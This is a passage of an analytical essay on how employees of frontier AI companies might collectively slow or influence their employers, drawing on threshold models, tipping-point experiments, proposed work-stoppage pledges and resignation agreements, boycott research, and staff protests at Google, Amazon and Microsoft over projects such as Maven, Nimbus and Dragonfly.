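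Friendships can affect who joins. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person will join once half the crowd has, but only 48 of 100 people have joined so far. If the person knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and counts friends double, the share who have joined looks like 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. An action that looks small across a company could therefore draw in the rest of a close team once most of its members have joined. But in simulations of the group with the missing threshold, participation seldom exceeded five to ten people, even with friendships included.

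People in Granovetter's model also follow their thresholds unrealistically exactly, so someone with a threshold of 30 never acts when only 29 others have. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people act early, hesitate or change their minds, with an average error rate of 3%. They tested groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point. Under his rules, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With the errors, all of them reached it. Groups of 1,000 got there faster because more people might act early and fill a gap in the thresholds. Groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before.

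A research team might have about ten people, so two teams with the same worries could easily behave differently. The encouraging result for larger groups may not apply to a workplace, because people in this model can join by mistake and withdraw without consequences, while an engineer who walks out on an impulse may have no job to return to.

### A quarter of the group, or 3.5% of a country

Threshold models don't establish how large a committed minority has to be in practice. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired people at random, showed both partners a photograph of a face, and asked each to type a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only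 their partner's choice, but each group soon settled on one name.

The researchers then added confederates, who kept using a new name whatever their partners did. They ran five trials, each with one group in which confederates made up less than 25% and another in which they made up 25% or more. All five smaller minorities failed, and by the end an average of only 6% of the other players in those groups were using the new name. All five larger minorities won over more than half of the others. The largest minority to fail was 21% of its group, and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one trial, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

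The experiment did not support earlier theoretical work suggesting that 10% might be enough, so a minority of up to a tenth may be too small. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% figure is not universal. In their model, the required share rises when people remember more of their past interactions, though it stays well below half.

The naming game also differs from a risky act at work in several ways:

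- Players had no reason to prefer one name to another. Many employees have a financial interest in what the company already does.
- Switching too early cost a player a small payment, whereas an employee who acts too early can lose a job.
- The confederates risked nothing, and no employer was trying to find and remove them.
- The minority had to change what most people did. Employees may need only enough people to delay a model, and in the earlier example 1% of the staff could do that if they all came from the training team.

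The game is closer to workplace habits, such as objecting aloud when a manager cuts a safety test short. On a team of 20, five people who always objected might make objecting normal. But people who objected would not necessarily stop work too.

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth is known for a much lower figure, 3.5%. In a dataset of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, Chenoweth found that none had failed after at least 3.5% of the country's population took part in a single peak event, such as a mass demonstration. According to the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, all of these campaigns sought to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory.

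In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) describes the 3.5% figure as a summary of past movements that doesn't guarantee anything about future ones. Newer research found an exception in Bahrain, where a movement failed after more than 6% of the population took part. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%.

At a company of 4,000 people, 3.5% is 140, and nothing in the data suggests that 140 employees can change company policy. In a country of 340 million, 3.5% is about 12 million people, and a crowd that size usually has far more supporters at home. It can bring cities to a halt and lead officials or soldiers to change sides. The 140 employees might have no other supporters at the company. A company can also dismiss and replace its staff, which a government can't do with its citizens. Chenoweth warns that the 3.5% rule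 may not apply to movements with other kinds of goals.

### A pledge to stop work together

Organisers who can't find enough people willing to go first could try a conditional pledge, in which nobody has to act until enough others have promised to. In Granovetter's stalled group of 100, a pledge among three people would be enough. The person with a threshold of 0 and the two people with a threshold of 2 each promise to walk out if the other two do. All three leave together, the person with a threshold of 3 follows, and eventually all 100 have walked out.

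*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes such a pledge for seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It would work as follows:

1. An organiser surveys employees to learn whether they would sign any version of the pledge, and what stops them if not.
2. If enough people are interested, the organiser opens a secure website. Each signatory promises to stop work on making AI more capable for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every company sign.
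3. Signatories give their real names and prove where they work. The website keeps the names secret but publishes a running count for each company, under labels such as "Org. A".
4. If every company reaches *N*, the website publishes the names and the stoppage begins. Signatories can take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

The author took the idea partly from biologists who agreed to stop working towards mirror life, organisms made of mirror-image molecules. Those biologists gave up one line of research, but AI researchers would be stopping their employers' main business.

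Requiring *N* signatures at every company reassures people that rivals won't overtake their employer, but makes the pledge much less likely to take effect. If each of the seven companies independently had an 80% chance of reaching *N*, all seven would reach it only about 21% of the time. The author expects Chinese researchers to face closer government scrutiny and possibly punishments worse than losing their jobs, so their chances of reaching *N* are probably far below 80%. But if some companies are left out, they could catch up during a long pause. One commenter on the post estimates that the companies they trust least are two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI employees to join.

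Who signs matters more than the choice of *N*, because the employees a company can least spare are on the training team. A pledge that counted only training staff would be a stronger threat, but the company would have fewer people to suspect of signing.

The pledge also contains no demands for the companies to meet, so leaders who wanted the staff back early could not get them by making concessions and would probably wait out the *K* months. The author hopes mainly to win time for safety research and draw governments' attention. Signatories who wanted to change company policy would have to add a demand and a promise to return early if the company met it.

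People who sign also might not stop work. Signing is easy while the count is far from *N*. As it gets closer, nervous people may withdraw, and because the count is public, they can see when to do it. The author would let people withdraw if their circumstances change, so the website might also need a deadline for withdrawing.

### An agreement to resign

Another 2026 post on LessWrong starts with a researcher who joins a company because of its safety promises and tells her new boss that she will quit if the company breaks them. When the company does break them, her resignation alone is unlikely to change its decision, but if she stays, her next threat to quit will be less convincing.

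The author proposes that employees make the threat together:

1. Employees agree on a list of red lines, meaning actions by the company that would make them resign.
2. They all sign the same text. Hundreds of slightly different promises would be hard for an employer to take seriously.
3. A third party keeps the names secret and tells the employer only how many people have signed.
4. If the company crosses a red line, the signatories resign. The third party might also decide whether the company has crossed one.

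This agreement works best if nobody ever has to resign, because signatories lose their bargaining power when they leave. Unlike the pledge to stop work, it also gives the company a clear way to avoid the walkout. A company that wanted to prove its commitment to safety might even welcome a large number of signatories.

Choosing the red lines is the hardest part. They must be serious enough that people would give up their stock over them, but if they are too extreme, the company may not cross one until resigning can no longer help. The company will also look for ways around the wording. Suppose the red line is releasing a model that fails a particular test for help with biological weapons. The company could release the model to selected customers and call it a trial, replace the test, or retrain the model just enough to pass. A broader phrase such as "a reckless release" would cover all of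 these, but it would also let signatories with stock to lose decide that the release wasn't reckless. A third party could make the decision instead, but then people would argue over who that should be.

The conditional pledge is harder for companies to exploit because it takes effect when enough people sign, and nothing the company does can trigger it. Managers could still blur the line between safety and capabilities work. Research into how models work internally can serve both, so a manager could rename a signatory's project and leave the work nearly the same.

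The resignation agreement, as described, also brings back the problem of going first, because it sets no minimum number of signers. If only three people have signed when the company crosses a line, those three have promised to resign. Adding a minimum, as in the conditional pledge, would protect them.

### Secrecy, visas and stock

Both schemes have to check that signatories work at the company without letting the company find out who they are. The obvious method is to email each person's work address, but the employer runs that email system. The pledge's author thinks there is probably no risk-free method. A trusted person could check badges or payslips outside work, but this is slower, and that person would know every name.

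Software could reduce the need for trust. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, keeps reports encrypted and contacts a lawyer only when enough people have named the same attacker. A pledge could similarly keep names unreadable until enough employees had signed, though somebody would still have to act on the list.

Even perfect verification shows only where people work, not what they intend. A manager could ask loyal employees to sign the pledge so that it reached *N* while the sincere group was still small. The website would then publish everyone's names, and the company would learn who its critics were. A low count can also do harm, because an employer that hears that 12 of its 4,000 employees have promised to resign may worry less than before.

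Visas make some people's thresholds for joining much higher. Holders of an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers, have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing their jobs. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States got their education elsewhere, mostly in China and India, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents. Resigning starts the 60 days at once, so visa holders would need a new sponsor ready, perhaps a non-profit. The pledge is less risky for them because they could keep coming to work and do only safety research, but the company might dismiss them for refusing their assigned tasks.

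Unvested stock also makes the pledge cheaper to honour than the resignation agreement. An employee with $3 million of stock that vests in equal quarterly parts over three years would forfeit all of it by resigning. Three months of unpaid leave might cost one quarter's vesting, or $250,000, if the company takes the employee back. More people would probably sign the pledge, but each of them would be less of a threat to the company.

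Neither proposal had any signatories when its author published it. The pledge's author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who would, adding that even the survey would probably need a university or similar partner to review its ethics. It is unclear whether anyone has taken up either idea since. AI employees did sign other statements in large numbers in 2026, but these required less of them. "We Will Not Be Divided", the letter from Google and OpenAI staff about military uses of AI, appealed to company leaders. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI, according to Fortune.

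The closest thing to a successful pledge is still the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023. Employees didn't need to sign in secret, partly because Microsoft had jobs available for all of them. By the time the last 200 signed, refusing was probably more awkward than signing.

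## How public attention raises the cost of refusing

Employees who are too few to delay a model can still embarrass the company building it. If they tell outsiders what worries them, customers, investors and lawmakers may react, and the company has to listen to these groups even if it could easily replace the employees. In the inequality *F* + *rT* > *C*, publicity adds to *F*, the one-off harm to the company from refusing. Researchers have measured some of this harm by studying boycotts and protests, although most of the protesters in these studies came from outside the companies.

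### From a complaint to a decision

If three engineers tell a newspaper that their company cut a safety test from two months to one week, readers have more reason to believe them than a campaign group making the same accusation. The engineers were there, and they are probably not speaking out for personal gain, since they are risking their jobs and stock.

Managers who handle internal complaints seem to care a lot about motive. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) describes a study of 2 million employee reports filed between 2004 and 2017. Managers substantiated second-hand reports nearly twice as often as first-hand ones, and tended to think that people who reported second-hand were trying to help. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019) quotes someone familiar with such reports: "people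 don't submit petty or selfish secondhand accounts." An engineer who warns of a danger to the public, rather than complaining about pay, may get the same benefit of the doubt.

Insiders can also make a company look hypocritical. The Institute for Public Relations summarises research in which people watched employees speak against their employer. The more absorbed viewers became, the more hypocritical they thought the company was, and those who saw more hypocrisy rated its reputation lower. AI companies that use promises of safety to attract staff and customers are probably more exposed to this than companies that never made such promises. Former OpenAI staff who spoke out before mid-2024 were especially believable because they risked losing their vested stock under their exit agreements.

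Once the press reports the complaint, each audience can harm the company in a different way. Recruits can go elsewhere. According to a survey in Raconteur, most people in the UK say they would not apply to a company under a popular boycott. People often say this and then take the job anyway, but a top researcher with four offers gives up little by turning one down.

Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, says in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott hardly affects sales. People keep buying out of habit, and many who join a boycott were never customers.

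Politicians seem to react to boycotts. McDonnell et al. found that after a company was boycotted, politicians returned a larger share of its campaign contributions. The company also received fewer invitations to appear before Congress and fewer government contracts. Similar reactions could hurt an AI company that sells to governments and wants to influence how they regulate it.

Managers then compare the cost of refusing with the cost of conceding, but they can often reduce the bad publicity without doing what the protesters asked. Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving* reports that well-regarded companies raised their charitable giving by up to 30% after boycotts. Suppose bad publicity over the shortened safety test would cost the company $100 million, and restoring the full test would cost $70 million. Restoring it would be cheaper. But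 if a $10 million gift to university safety research would halve the harm from publicity, refusing would cost $60 million, including the gift, and the company would keep the shorter test.

### What makes companies give in

The best evidence on when companies concede is *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008), a study of boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and this effect was stronger if their reputation had recently fallen.

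Sources give different figures for how many companies conceded. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* quotes King's business school's summary of the study, in which 53 of 144 companies (37%) gave in. King's profile at the Scholars Strategy Network puts the figure at 25%. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) describes King's later work with Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Sarah Soule, in which about 22% of 210 boycotts ended in a concession. Even 22% is fairly high, but all of these boycotts had already attracted attention.

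In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), King measured how 133 boycotts affected share prices by comparing each company's share movements with an estimate of what they would normally have been, given the movement of the whole market. The Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives the results for 177 companies. Shares fell by an average of 0.5% when activists announced a boycott, and by 0.7% for each day that national coverage continued. Companies with excellent reputations attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones, and King advises them to concede early.

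An earlier study by King and Soule suggests that a protest can matter even if few people join it. They examined 342 protests against American companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. Over the 26 days around a protest, the company's shares fell about 1% more than expected. Each extra paragraph in the newspaper was associated with a further fall of about a tenth of a percentage point, while the number of protesters made no clear difference. According to BYU News, King thinks the best weapon of a discontented "little guy" is "the media giving the story a lot of space". A few engineers with a detailed story might therefore hurt a company more than a much larger group with a vague one.

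The averages make these effects look much more certain than they are. When King and Soule left out protests that coincided with other major company news, the average fall shrank to 0.4% and was only borderline significant. Results also varied, with a standard deviation of almost nine percentage points, so executives couldn't tell from the share price whether any one protest had hurt the company.

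The percentages may also be misleading for very large companies, because the companies in King's data were mostly far smaller. A fall of 0.7% at a company worth $500 billion would be $3.5 billion, more than 17 times the permanent loss in the earlier example of 40 people leaving the training team, but a fall over two days may reverse within a month. Investors may also dislike the concession more than the protest. For example, agreeing to staff demands to hold a model back for three months could lower the share price more than a week of bad headlines would.

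Coverage may not be the reason companies concede, either. Newspapers write more about serious accusations, and companies may fix serious problems partly because they are serious. King controlled for several differences between boycotts and between companies, but he couldn't randomly assign coverage.

Little of this research is about staff. Equitable Growth's *Employee Activism* grant (2023) funded a doctoral student to study, among other things, how employee protests affect share prices, so the question was still open then. Staff protests could have larger effects than protests by outsiders, since they reveal that something is wrong inside the company. In King and Soule's data, protests over labour or consumer issues lowered share prices by about four to six percentage points more than other protests. Investors might see a safety protest by engineers as a labour problem, or as one more argument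 about ethics.

By 2017 King also doubted that the tactic would keep working. So many groups were targeting companies that the public couldn't follow any one controversy for long, and he thought a company might do better to "wait it out".

### Four protests at Google and Amazon

Four well-known staff protests from 2018 and 2019, none of them about military work, show what employees can win through public attention. Each share is a fraction of the company's whole workforce at the time. For Google, that means the workforce of its parent company, Alphabet.

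| | Staff who took part | Main demand | Outside support | Result | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google walkout, November 2018 | 20,000 of 94,000 (21%) | End forced arbitration of harassment and discrimination claims | Press, #MeToo movement | Google ended it for sexual harassment claims within a week, and for all employee disputes in 2019 | Yes, and a 2022 law covers sexual harassment claims |
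| Project Dragonfly, 2018 | 1,400 of 89,000 (1.6%) | Ethics review, later cancellation | Amnesty International, members of Congress, the US vice-president | Google ended the project | Apparently |
| AI ethics council, April 2019 | 2,300 of 103,000 (2.2%) | Remove one member | Academics and civil rights groups | Google dissolved the whole council | Yes |
| Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, 2019 | 8,700 of 650,000 (1.3%) | Zero emissions by 2030, no cloud services for oil and gas extraction | Shareholders, climate strikers | Amazon promised net zero by 2040 | The promise did, but emissions rose by about a third by 2024 |

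The Google walkout began after the *New York Times* reported how the company had treated executives accused of sexual misconduct, one of whom left with $90 million. About 20,000 people took part in 50 cities, according to Board Agenda (2018). They made up a fifth of the company, but Everything PR News' *Employee Activism Communications* names only seven organisers, who prepared the walkout with a small team in about a week.

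Forced arbitration obliges employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Google changed its rule a week after the walkout, so the staff were probably decisive. The rule was also easy to give up, because Microsoft had already dropped its own for sexual harassment claims in 2017 and few employees ever bring such a claim. Google rejected the demand for an employee representative on its board, which would have given staff some lasting power. Two of the organisers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, said that managers had retaliated against them, which Google denied. Both left in 2019.

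Dragonfly was a Google search app for China that would have blocked results about subjects like human rights and peaceful protest. Most Google employees learned of it in August 2018 from the news site The Intercept. About 1,400 signed an internal letter asking for more openness and an ethics review, and several hundred later signed a public letter demanding that Google cancel the project. A senior scientist, Jack Poulson, resigned in protest. The US vice-president told Google to stop the project, and members of Congress questioned Google's chief executive about it. Google's privacy staff also objected that the team had used search data from a Chinese website without their review. The Intercept reported that the team then lost access to the data, which effectively halted its work.

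It is hard to tell which of these pressures was decisive. Google would have faced pressure from Washington even without the petition. But politicians could object only because someone had revealed the project, so the leak may have mattered more than the 1,400 signatures. The privacy reviewers slowed the project by doing their jobs, which required no publicity.

In March 2019 Google appointed eight outsiders to advise it on AI ethics, including Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,300 employees signed a letter asking Google to remove her because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member had already withdrawn. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

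This case nearly passes the full test. Google reversed its recent decision to set up the council, the staff were probably the main reason, and the council never came back. But it is a poor model for safety campaigners. Google lost little by closing the council, which was due to meet four times that year and could not block anything. Employees had asked for a different member, but closing the council left Google's AI with less outside scrutiny.

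Many Amazon employees owned shares, which gave them a tool the others lacked. They used their shares to propose that the company publish a climate plan, and about 30% of votes supported the proposal in May 2019. Kellogg Insight reports that shareholder activism affects companies' long-term financial performance more than boycotts do, partly because analysts think shareholders know what is happening inside the company, as employees who own shares do. At Google, such a proposal could embarrass the founders but couldn't pass without their support, because they control a majority of the votes.

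Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, announced the 2040 target on 19 September 2019, the day before a planned staff walkout. The timing suggests that employees influenced the announcement, but they may not have been decisive, because Amazon had already begun setting climate goals that February. The target was also ten years later than the employees wanted, and Amazon kept its oil and gas customers.

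The publicity of 2019 did little to protect the group's leaders. Seven months later, in April 2020, Amazon fired two of them, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, who had also criticised conditions in its warehouses during the pandemic. At the company's annual meeting, Bezos defended its firings of activists, saying employees could criticise working conditions but were not "allowed to not follow internal policies" (Fortune, 2020). Amazon settled with the two women in 2021, after US labour officials found merit in their complaint. The group survived, and in November 2025 more than 1,000 employees signed a letter it organised against Amazon's rapid development of AI.

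Three of these protests involved less than 3% of the staff, which is encouraging for small minorities. But none of the companies gave up anything central to its business. Dragonfly was the most valuable project that staff helped to stop, and Google did not know whether China would ever let it launch. In the same year, Google decided not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that was small by Google's standards.

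A minor concession can still grow. Kellogg Insight describes how companies targeted by activists often set up a social responsibility committee or began publishing a social responsibility report. Between 1993 and 2009, the share of large companies with such a committee rose from about 13% to 28%, and the share publishing a report rose from almost none to 26%. These reforms usually lasted because companies had to hire people to run them, including some former activists, and those employees then argued for the cause from inside. An AI company that agreed to publish a detailed safety report before each release might similarly need a team to write it. A body without permanent staff can fade away, as DeepMind's ethics board did after one meeting.

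### Protests that nobody reports

Famous cases make staff protests look more successful than they are. A petition that managers quietly reject may never reach a newspaper, and employees who fail have little reason to publicize it. King's data have the same gap, because they include only boycotts that received at least some national coverage. Some successes also go unreported, such as when managers drop a project after a few objections in a meeting, and these would be hard for any researcher to count.

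*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) gives the broadest recent count. Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, searched American newspapers for actions by staff at Google and Microsoft and found 11,859 articles. He and a colleague narrowed these down by title, read 1,201 in full and identified 153 separate actions from the late 1980s to March 2025.

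Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22% of the actions, and lawsuits made up 16%. The most common cause was pay, benefits and other working conditions, at 28%. Opposition to war and support for Palestinians together accounted for 14%. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Abdalla thinks that companies have become harsher towards activists, but he notes that newspapers may have lost interest.

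When he compared his list with another database of tech workers' actions, only about 40% of the actions appeared in both. If the two lists were independent samples, each would be missing more than half of the actions that took place. This estimate is rough because the other database includes only collective actions, but most of the failures probably appear in neither.

### Whether radicals help moderates

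Abdalla also consulted eight current and former employees of large tech companies. Those who took part in his ranking exercise had all joined protests at Google or Microsoft. He gave them sets of four actions, drawn from a list of 37, and asked which would have the most and least impact and which would carry the most and least risk. Five people completed all 74 sets.

The activists generally thought riskier actions achieved more. They rated strikes and disruptive protests at work as both the most effective forms of protest and the riskiest. They considered resigning in protest much more effective than leaving quietly and only slightly riskier. Building a community of like-minded colleagues ranked high in general but fell to the middle when they needed quick results. These are the opinions of a few committed activists, and Abdalla presents them as a guide to how they think.

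Abdalla mainly argues that tech workers need a radical flank, a group within the movement that demands more and uses more disruptive tactics. Managers who face only moderates can ignore them. If a more threatening group appears, managers may prefer to make a deal with the moderates. He cites the American civil rights movement, in which Martin Luther King Jr. could warn that people would turn to leaders such as Malcolm X if nonviolence failed. In an AI company, a few employees who called for an end to all training might make a request for outside safety tests look modest.

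Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2022 the sociologist Brent Simpson and two colleagues found that people supported a moderate group more after reading about a radical group in the same movement. The effect came from the radicals' tactics rather than their goals. But these were online experiments about animal rights and climate change, and the participants had no power to fire anyone.

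Abdalla acknowledges that radicals can also discredit everyone who agrees with them. Outsiders may not distinguish radicals from moderates, and an employer may not want to. If one employee sabotages a training run, the company has an excuse to restrict access for all safety staff and to treat the next petition as a security problem. Other research he cites found that violent radicals brought more repression without necessarily setting the movement back. Repression is easier in a company than in a democracy, since managers can fire the moderates too.

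Violence has already caused trouble for the AI safety movement. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man who had posted 34 messages in an online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Many people on social media cheered the attack, but their support is unlikely to help an employee who wants to talk privately with Altman about testing.

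Abdalla stresses that a radical flank doesn't have to be violent. Employees who announce that they will refuse all capabilities work are radical by their industry's standards but threaten nobody. They would probably help moderate colleagues more if both groups asked for the same first step, because the company could then satisfy the moderates without wondering what the radicals wanted.

### What the public wants from AI companies

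A June 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In spring 2026, Transformer reported on an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their net opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development.

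The public worries less about the dangers that concern many safety staff than about other risks from AI. Jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance rank fairly high, but existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future) came last in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic, according to Transformer. Some campaigners therefore want to build a coalition around jobs and children's safety. The commentator Anton Leicht objects that such a coalition might drop existential risk as soon as it had to choose between priorities.

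Most of this concern doesn't put pressure on any particular company. Someone who fears for their job has no reason to blame Anthropic more than OpenAI, so neither company gains much by conceding alone. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in March 2026. Campaigners at such protests have asked chief executives to commit to a pause if every other company does too, and a company can agree to that without changing anything.

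Individual companies have given in to pressure when people could connect a specific product to a specific harm. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a week after two parents sued it over their teenager's suicide. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, banned under-18s from open-ended conversations that autumn after similar lawsuits. In both cases, the company had to answer to a court and its own customers, and the remedy affected one product.

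Employees could supply that kind of detail for other risks, which would give customers something more specific to act on than "AI is moving too fast." A customer could ask, for example, why a company released a particular model after cutting its testing for biological weapons risks from two months to one week. A bank or government department might even refuse to renew its contract until it gets an answer.

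## Staff protests over military contracts, 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, employees at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have repeatedly asked their employers not to let armed forces use the companies' technology for killing or mass surveillance. The size of the contracts, the job market and the government's attitude have changed while the demand has stayed nearly the same, so comparing the disputes gives some idea of when it succeeds. Google's staff won the first dispute in 2018, and no group of employees has won as much since.

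### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts search drone video, at first to target bombing strikes on Islamic State. Google joined it in September 2017. According to The Intercept (2018), the company tried to hide its role by working through a contractor in Virginia. Journalists revealed the contract in March 2018.

Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) reported that nearly 4,000 employees had signed an internal petition asking Google to cancel its Pentagon contract immediately and adopt a policy against military work. They made up about 4.7% of Alphabet's 85,000 employees at the time. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter, and nearly a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the 18-month contract when it ended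 in March 2019.

The staff were probably decisive. Google's managers had wanted the contract enough to conceal it, and spent weeks trying to calm employees before giving it up. Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) also describes the decision as a response to internal protest. Without the leak, though, most of the 4,000 employees who signed would not have known about the contract.

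Google gave up very little by conceding. Executives described the contract as worth $9 million, which Alphabet took in as revenue about every 45 minutes in 2017. The Intercept found that executives expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, but even that was less than one day's revenue. Google also didn't have to break an agreement, since it could let the contract expire. If replacing each engineer who resigned cost $500,000 (an invented figure), a dozen resignations would have cost $6 million, two-thirds of the contract's value, not counting any harm to recruitment.

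A much smaller group, nine engineers in Google's cloud division, also got its way that year. They refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates a customer's computers from other networks. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts, but a senior executive postponed it after hearing their objections. The nine were about 0.01% of Google's 85,000 employees, but they were the ones who would have done the work. Google later built an air-gapped cloud anyway, and by 2024 the US government had approved it for top-secret data.

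Six days after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles, which promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would continue to work with the military in other areas. That October it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it might have lost anyway.

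Google's staff changed what their own company did, but the Pentagon was able to continue Project Maven without Google. Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

### Project Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that the terms bar both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies. Google would have had to break the contract to leave Nimbus, whereas it could leave Maven by letting that contract expire.

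Google says its work with Israel is not aimed at sensitive or classified military tasks. Biddle (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the contract supplies Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers with advanced AI tools.

In October 2021 more than 90 Google employees and more than 300 at Amazon signed a letter against Project Nimbus, the two companies' cloud contract with the Israeli government. They stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The Google signatories were about 0.06% of the company's staff, and the letter did not stop the contract. The campaign grew after the war in Gaza began in 2023. On 16 April 2024 protesters occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, including the office of the cloud division's chief executive. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the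 next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in total. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the company was a business and not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

Replacing 50 people at $500,000 each would cost $25 million, about 4% of an equal share of the Nimbus contract. The protesters' colleagues also disagreed strongly about Israel and Gaza, so managers could treat the protest as a quarrel among employees that the company had to stop. The Maven campaign had largely avoided this difficulty.

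A protest at DeepMind also failed. In May 2024 about 200 employees, roughly 5% of the division, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. About the same share of Google's whole workforce had signed the Maven petition. The press did not report the DeepMind letter until August, and signatories said they had received no meaningful response.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promise it had made after Maven. Hassabis, who ran DeepMind at the time, co-wrote a post announcing new AI principles that contained no ban on weapons or surveillance. He later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, who was then a research scientist at DeepMind, says in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that this remark cannot be reconciled with the announcement.

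Other companies were also moving towards military work. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, points to some evidence that large AI companies were doing more of it while their workers resisted less.

### Microsoft's partial withdrawal in 2025

Microsoft is the best counterexample to this trend, though its staff were only partly responsible. In May 2024, an employee group called No Azure for Apartheid began a petition against selling Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to the Israeli military. About 1,500 people signed it, roughly 0.7% of the company's 228,000 staff. Over the next year, members interrupted company events, and Microsoft fired several of them. In May 2025, the company said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

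Press reports prompted Microsoft to act. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft announced an outside investigation nine days later. On 25 September it said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

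The petition had achieved nothing visible in 15 months, while the Guardian's article led to a result in seven weeks. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the Guardian in his message to staff and said its reporters had information that Microsoft could not get, because the company doesn't look at its customers' data. But the reporters had relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company. A few employees who talked to journalists may have achieved more than the 1,500 who signed the petition.

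The protests also intensified in August, when demonstrators camped at Microsoft's headquarters and occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired four employees over these protests a few weeks before it cut off the services. The demonstrations probably made it harder for Microsoft to let the investigation drag on, but nobody outside the company can tell how much harder.

Investors probably influenced Microsoft least. More than 60 shareholders had asked for a report on how the company checks for human rights abuses by its customers. Together they held about $80 million of shares, less than 0.003% of the company, and Microsoft acted before their proposal came to a vote.

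Conceding was also easy to justify because Microsoft's terms of service already banned mass surveillance of civilians, so the company could say it was enforcing a rule rather than giving in to protesters. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. As with Maven, the customer could find another supplier. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had quickly moved the recordings elsewhere and apparently planned to use Amazon's cloud.

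### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The Pentagon let Google leave quietly in the first of these disputes, but in 2026 it threatened companies that refused its terms. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), a memo of 9 January gave the Pentagon's AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use". The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which could also cost it other customers.

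The day before the deadline, organisers from outside the AI companies published "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter for employees of Google and OpenAI. It called on the leaders of both companies to stand together and refuse the same two uses. The signatories thought the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that the other would accept its terms. They wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

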